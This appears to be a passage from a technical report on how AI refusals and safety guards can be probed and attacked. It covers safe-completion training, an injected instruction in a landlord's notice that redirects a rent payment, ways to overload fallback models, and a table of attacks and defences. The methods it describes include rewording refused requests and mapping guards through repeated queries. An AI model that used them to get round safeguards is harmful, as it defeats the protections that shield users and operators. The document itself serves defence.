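Anthropic's charge for refusals will hardly matter to an attacker who needs only 14 answers to find a four-digit code. It is more of an obstacle to someone who sends many thousands of requests to map a guard, but it doesn't apply to cybersecurity refusals, where false positives are more common. Anthropic has given no figures on whether the charge has reduced attacks.

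### Safe completions

OpenAI has changed what its models write when they can't answer fully. Its earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about setting off a fireworks material, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. With this training, a user who was refused could get the answer by rewording the question.

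Safe-completion training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without usable details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI then trains it further with this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed, dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.1, while safe general guidance that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. A refusal that offers useful alternatives can also earn a high reward.

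The researchers trained and compared two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 real requests about potentially illegal activity.

| Models compared | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the same model | Replies judged safe | 87% | 90% |
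| Two versions of the same model | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Replies judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The results for the matched versions are better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. The matched results show a clear gain in helpfulness with about the same level of safety. In OpenAI's automatic grading, the matched model was also safer on requests with both good and harmful uses, but slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

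Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Other researchers have built on the idea. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains a defending model against an attacking one and rewards the defender for either completing a request safely or refusing it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the decision to refuse unchanged but steers the model towards giving explanations and constructive alternatives.

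*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. General answers to the ambiguous versions were often unsafe even when they gave no instructions, because they still revealed how something works or where it is weak. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that in detail. Small changes of wording could still move a model from a safe answer to an unsafe one, so the problem that OpenAI set out to solve remains. These results rely on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge safety.

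### Whether partial answers tell attackers more

A partial answer can show an attacker where the model's refusal boundary is. In three hand-picked pairs of examples in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), the model accepts the legitimate part of a request, identifies the risky part and declines only that. A flat refusal wouldn't reveal which part was the problem. Partial answers can also supply pieces of a larger answer, and Glukhov and colleagues showed that such pieces can be combined.

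On the other hand, a model with this training should react less to how a request sounds, so an attacker should gain less by comparing reworded versions. Yuan and colleagues graded each reply separately, so their results don't show how much an attacker could learn from a series of replies.

When the model's context contains a secret, a partial answer is clearly worse than a refusal, as MiMo's partly completed copying task showed. Safe completions work better for dangerous subjects than for passwords, because much of the knowledge around a dangerous subject is harmless, while any hint about a password is a leak.

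### Explanation or secrecy

Honest users have strong reasons to want explanations. Someone who is wrongly refused, like the cyber defenders in the study by Campbell and colleagues, can rephrase the request or look for help elsewhere if they know why it was refused. A visible fallback also lets users know that a weaker model wrote the answer, a disclosure researchers demanded in the dispute over Fable 5. Users can report a wrong block only if they know about it, and Anthropic uses such reports to narrow its safeguards.

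The same details help attackers. They can use an explanation to work out what to change in the next attempt, and a fallback label to confirm that a trigger worked. Someone who plans to plant text in a stranger's files can first test it on their own account, where they can see every notice. Restricting details to developers wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker can open a developer account.

Man and colleagues found a way to ease the conflict when the user is honest and somebody else is attacking. In their example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice. An attacker has added an instruction to the notice to send the money to a different account, and the guard blocks the payment. What happens next depends on the message:

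- If the guard gives only a fixed message, the agent abandons the rent change.
- If the guard explains that a new recipient must appear in two records, the attacker forges the second record.
- If the guard says that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient, the agent corrects the payment. The attacker learns of no condition that a forged record could meet.

The researchers developed guidance for writing such messages by having an attacking model and a guard take turns improving their written strategies. The attacker read every message the guard sent. Compared with the fixed message, the resulting guard let almost the same share of attacks succeed (31.1%), but agents completed more honest tasks during attacks, up from 58.6% to 68.4%. A guard trained against an attacker that couldn't see its messages let 39.5% of attacks succeed.

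Part of that improvement came from better decisions about what to block. Another test, with a stronger guard model, isolated the effect of the message by keeping the improved decision rules and changing only what the guard said. Completed tasks rose from 60.1% to 86.1%, while successful attacks stayed at about 22%. This is the best evidence that an explanation can help honest users without helping attackers. However, it comes from one training run, and the guard needs a copy of the user's original request that the attacker can't change.

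If the user is the attacker, the guard has no honest request to refer back to. Its message can still describe what the user may do next instead of what triggered the refusal. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy assistant that does something similar. When it rejects a question as outside its scope, it searches its approved documents for related material and suggests questions that can be answered from them. These suggestions show what the system permits and reveal little about the rule that caused the rejection.

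Telling users which model answered is easier to justify than telling them which rule was triggered. Users need to know which model they are relying on, and an attacker may be able to identify it from the quality of the answer anyway. The exact rule or score would help an attacker much more in planning the next attempt, so the operator should keep it in private records.

### When a refused step should stop the work

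In an automated process, software has to handle any refusal. Suppose the study app's publisher processes 200 sets of lecture notes every night. A model checks whether each set is suitable, summarises it and writes quiz questions, and then a program publishes the results.

| What happens | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| The model refuses to summarise one set of notes | Hold that set, continue with the others and try a different check |
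| A guard cuts off a summary partway | Discard the text and record the step as unfinished |
| The model refuses to judge whether a set is suitable | Withhold approval and try a different check, then ask a person if the result is still unclear |
| A set reaches publication with a result missing | Stop there, because students may read a mistake before anyone can correct it |
| The model suddenly refuses many sets | Pause the run and look for text that they share, such as a template or a tool's description |

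A refusal must never count as approval, just as an incomplete malware scan must not count as a clean result. The program should stop when the next step depends on the missing result and would be hard to undo. A second check, such as a model from another company or a conventional program, is useful if it is likely to fail for different reasons. A person should decide when the checks disagree, or when a wrong approval and a wrong rejection would both do serious harm.

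*CorrectGuard* (2026) could help decide which refusals need another check. It estimates whether a guard's decision is likely to be wrong, using only the text and the decision. In tests on three open guards, it helped less with the more accurate ones. It may also miss planted triggers, because a guard can be right that a paragraph is dangerous even though the user never asked for anything dangerous.

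The publisher can use the model's normal refusal rate to decide when to pause the whole run. If the model usually refuses 0.5% of documents, it will refuse about one set a night. Six or more in a night would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 nights, so that many is a good reason to investigate. But an attacker could upload six baited files to stop the run. If all the refused files came from one contributor, the program should hold that person's files and process the rest.

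Attackers can also overload the backup that handles refused requests. On Anthropic's API, if the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the developer gets the original refusal instead of an answer. Enough planted triggers could therefore use up the fallback model's capacity and leave other users with refusals. Attackers can overload human reviewers in the same way, so limiting how many files each contributor can have waiting for review would stop one contributor from filling the queue.

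A system can fix some problems without refusing. The *Carolina Guide* assistant corrects minor violations in a draft answer, rejects the draft only for major ones, and logs both. This gives the operator a record of mistakes while interrupting fewer users.

### Which defences suit which attacks

| Attack | Most useful defences | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Testing guesses about a secret | Keep the secret out of the model's context, or limit guesses | A few guesses, or leaks through answers that don't mention the secret |
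| Finding out which safeguard refused | Uniform wording and equal delays | Comparing which requests the system refuses |
| Copying a guard's decisions | Query limits, charges and monitoring for probing | Slow probing from many accounts |
| Rewording a refused request | Safe completions, and guards that read the answer | General answers that still reveal too much |
| Assembling an answer from permitted parts | Links between related requests, and a cost for new accounts | Requests from accounts that the service can't connect |
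| Making harmful text look like a refusal | Guards that judge the content of the whole reply | Disguises that the guard hasn't learned to recognise |
| Forcing a switch to a weaker model | A fallback model tested against attacks, with limited access to secrets and tools | Less capable answers |
| Planting text that causes refusals | Separate handling of each document, and a different check | Delays and extra costs |
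| Hiding malware behind a refusal | Further checks on every refused file | Malware that the model reads and wrongly approves |
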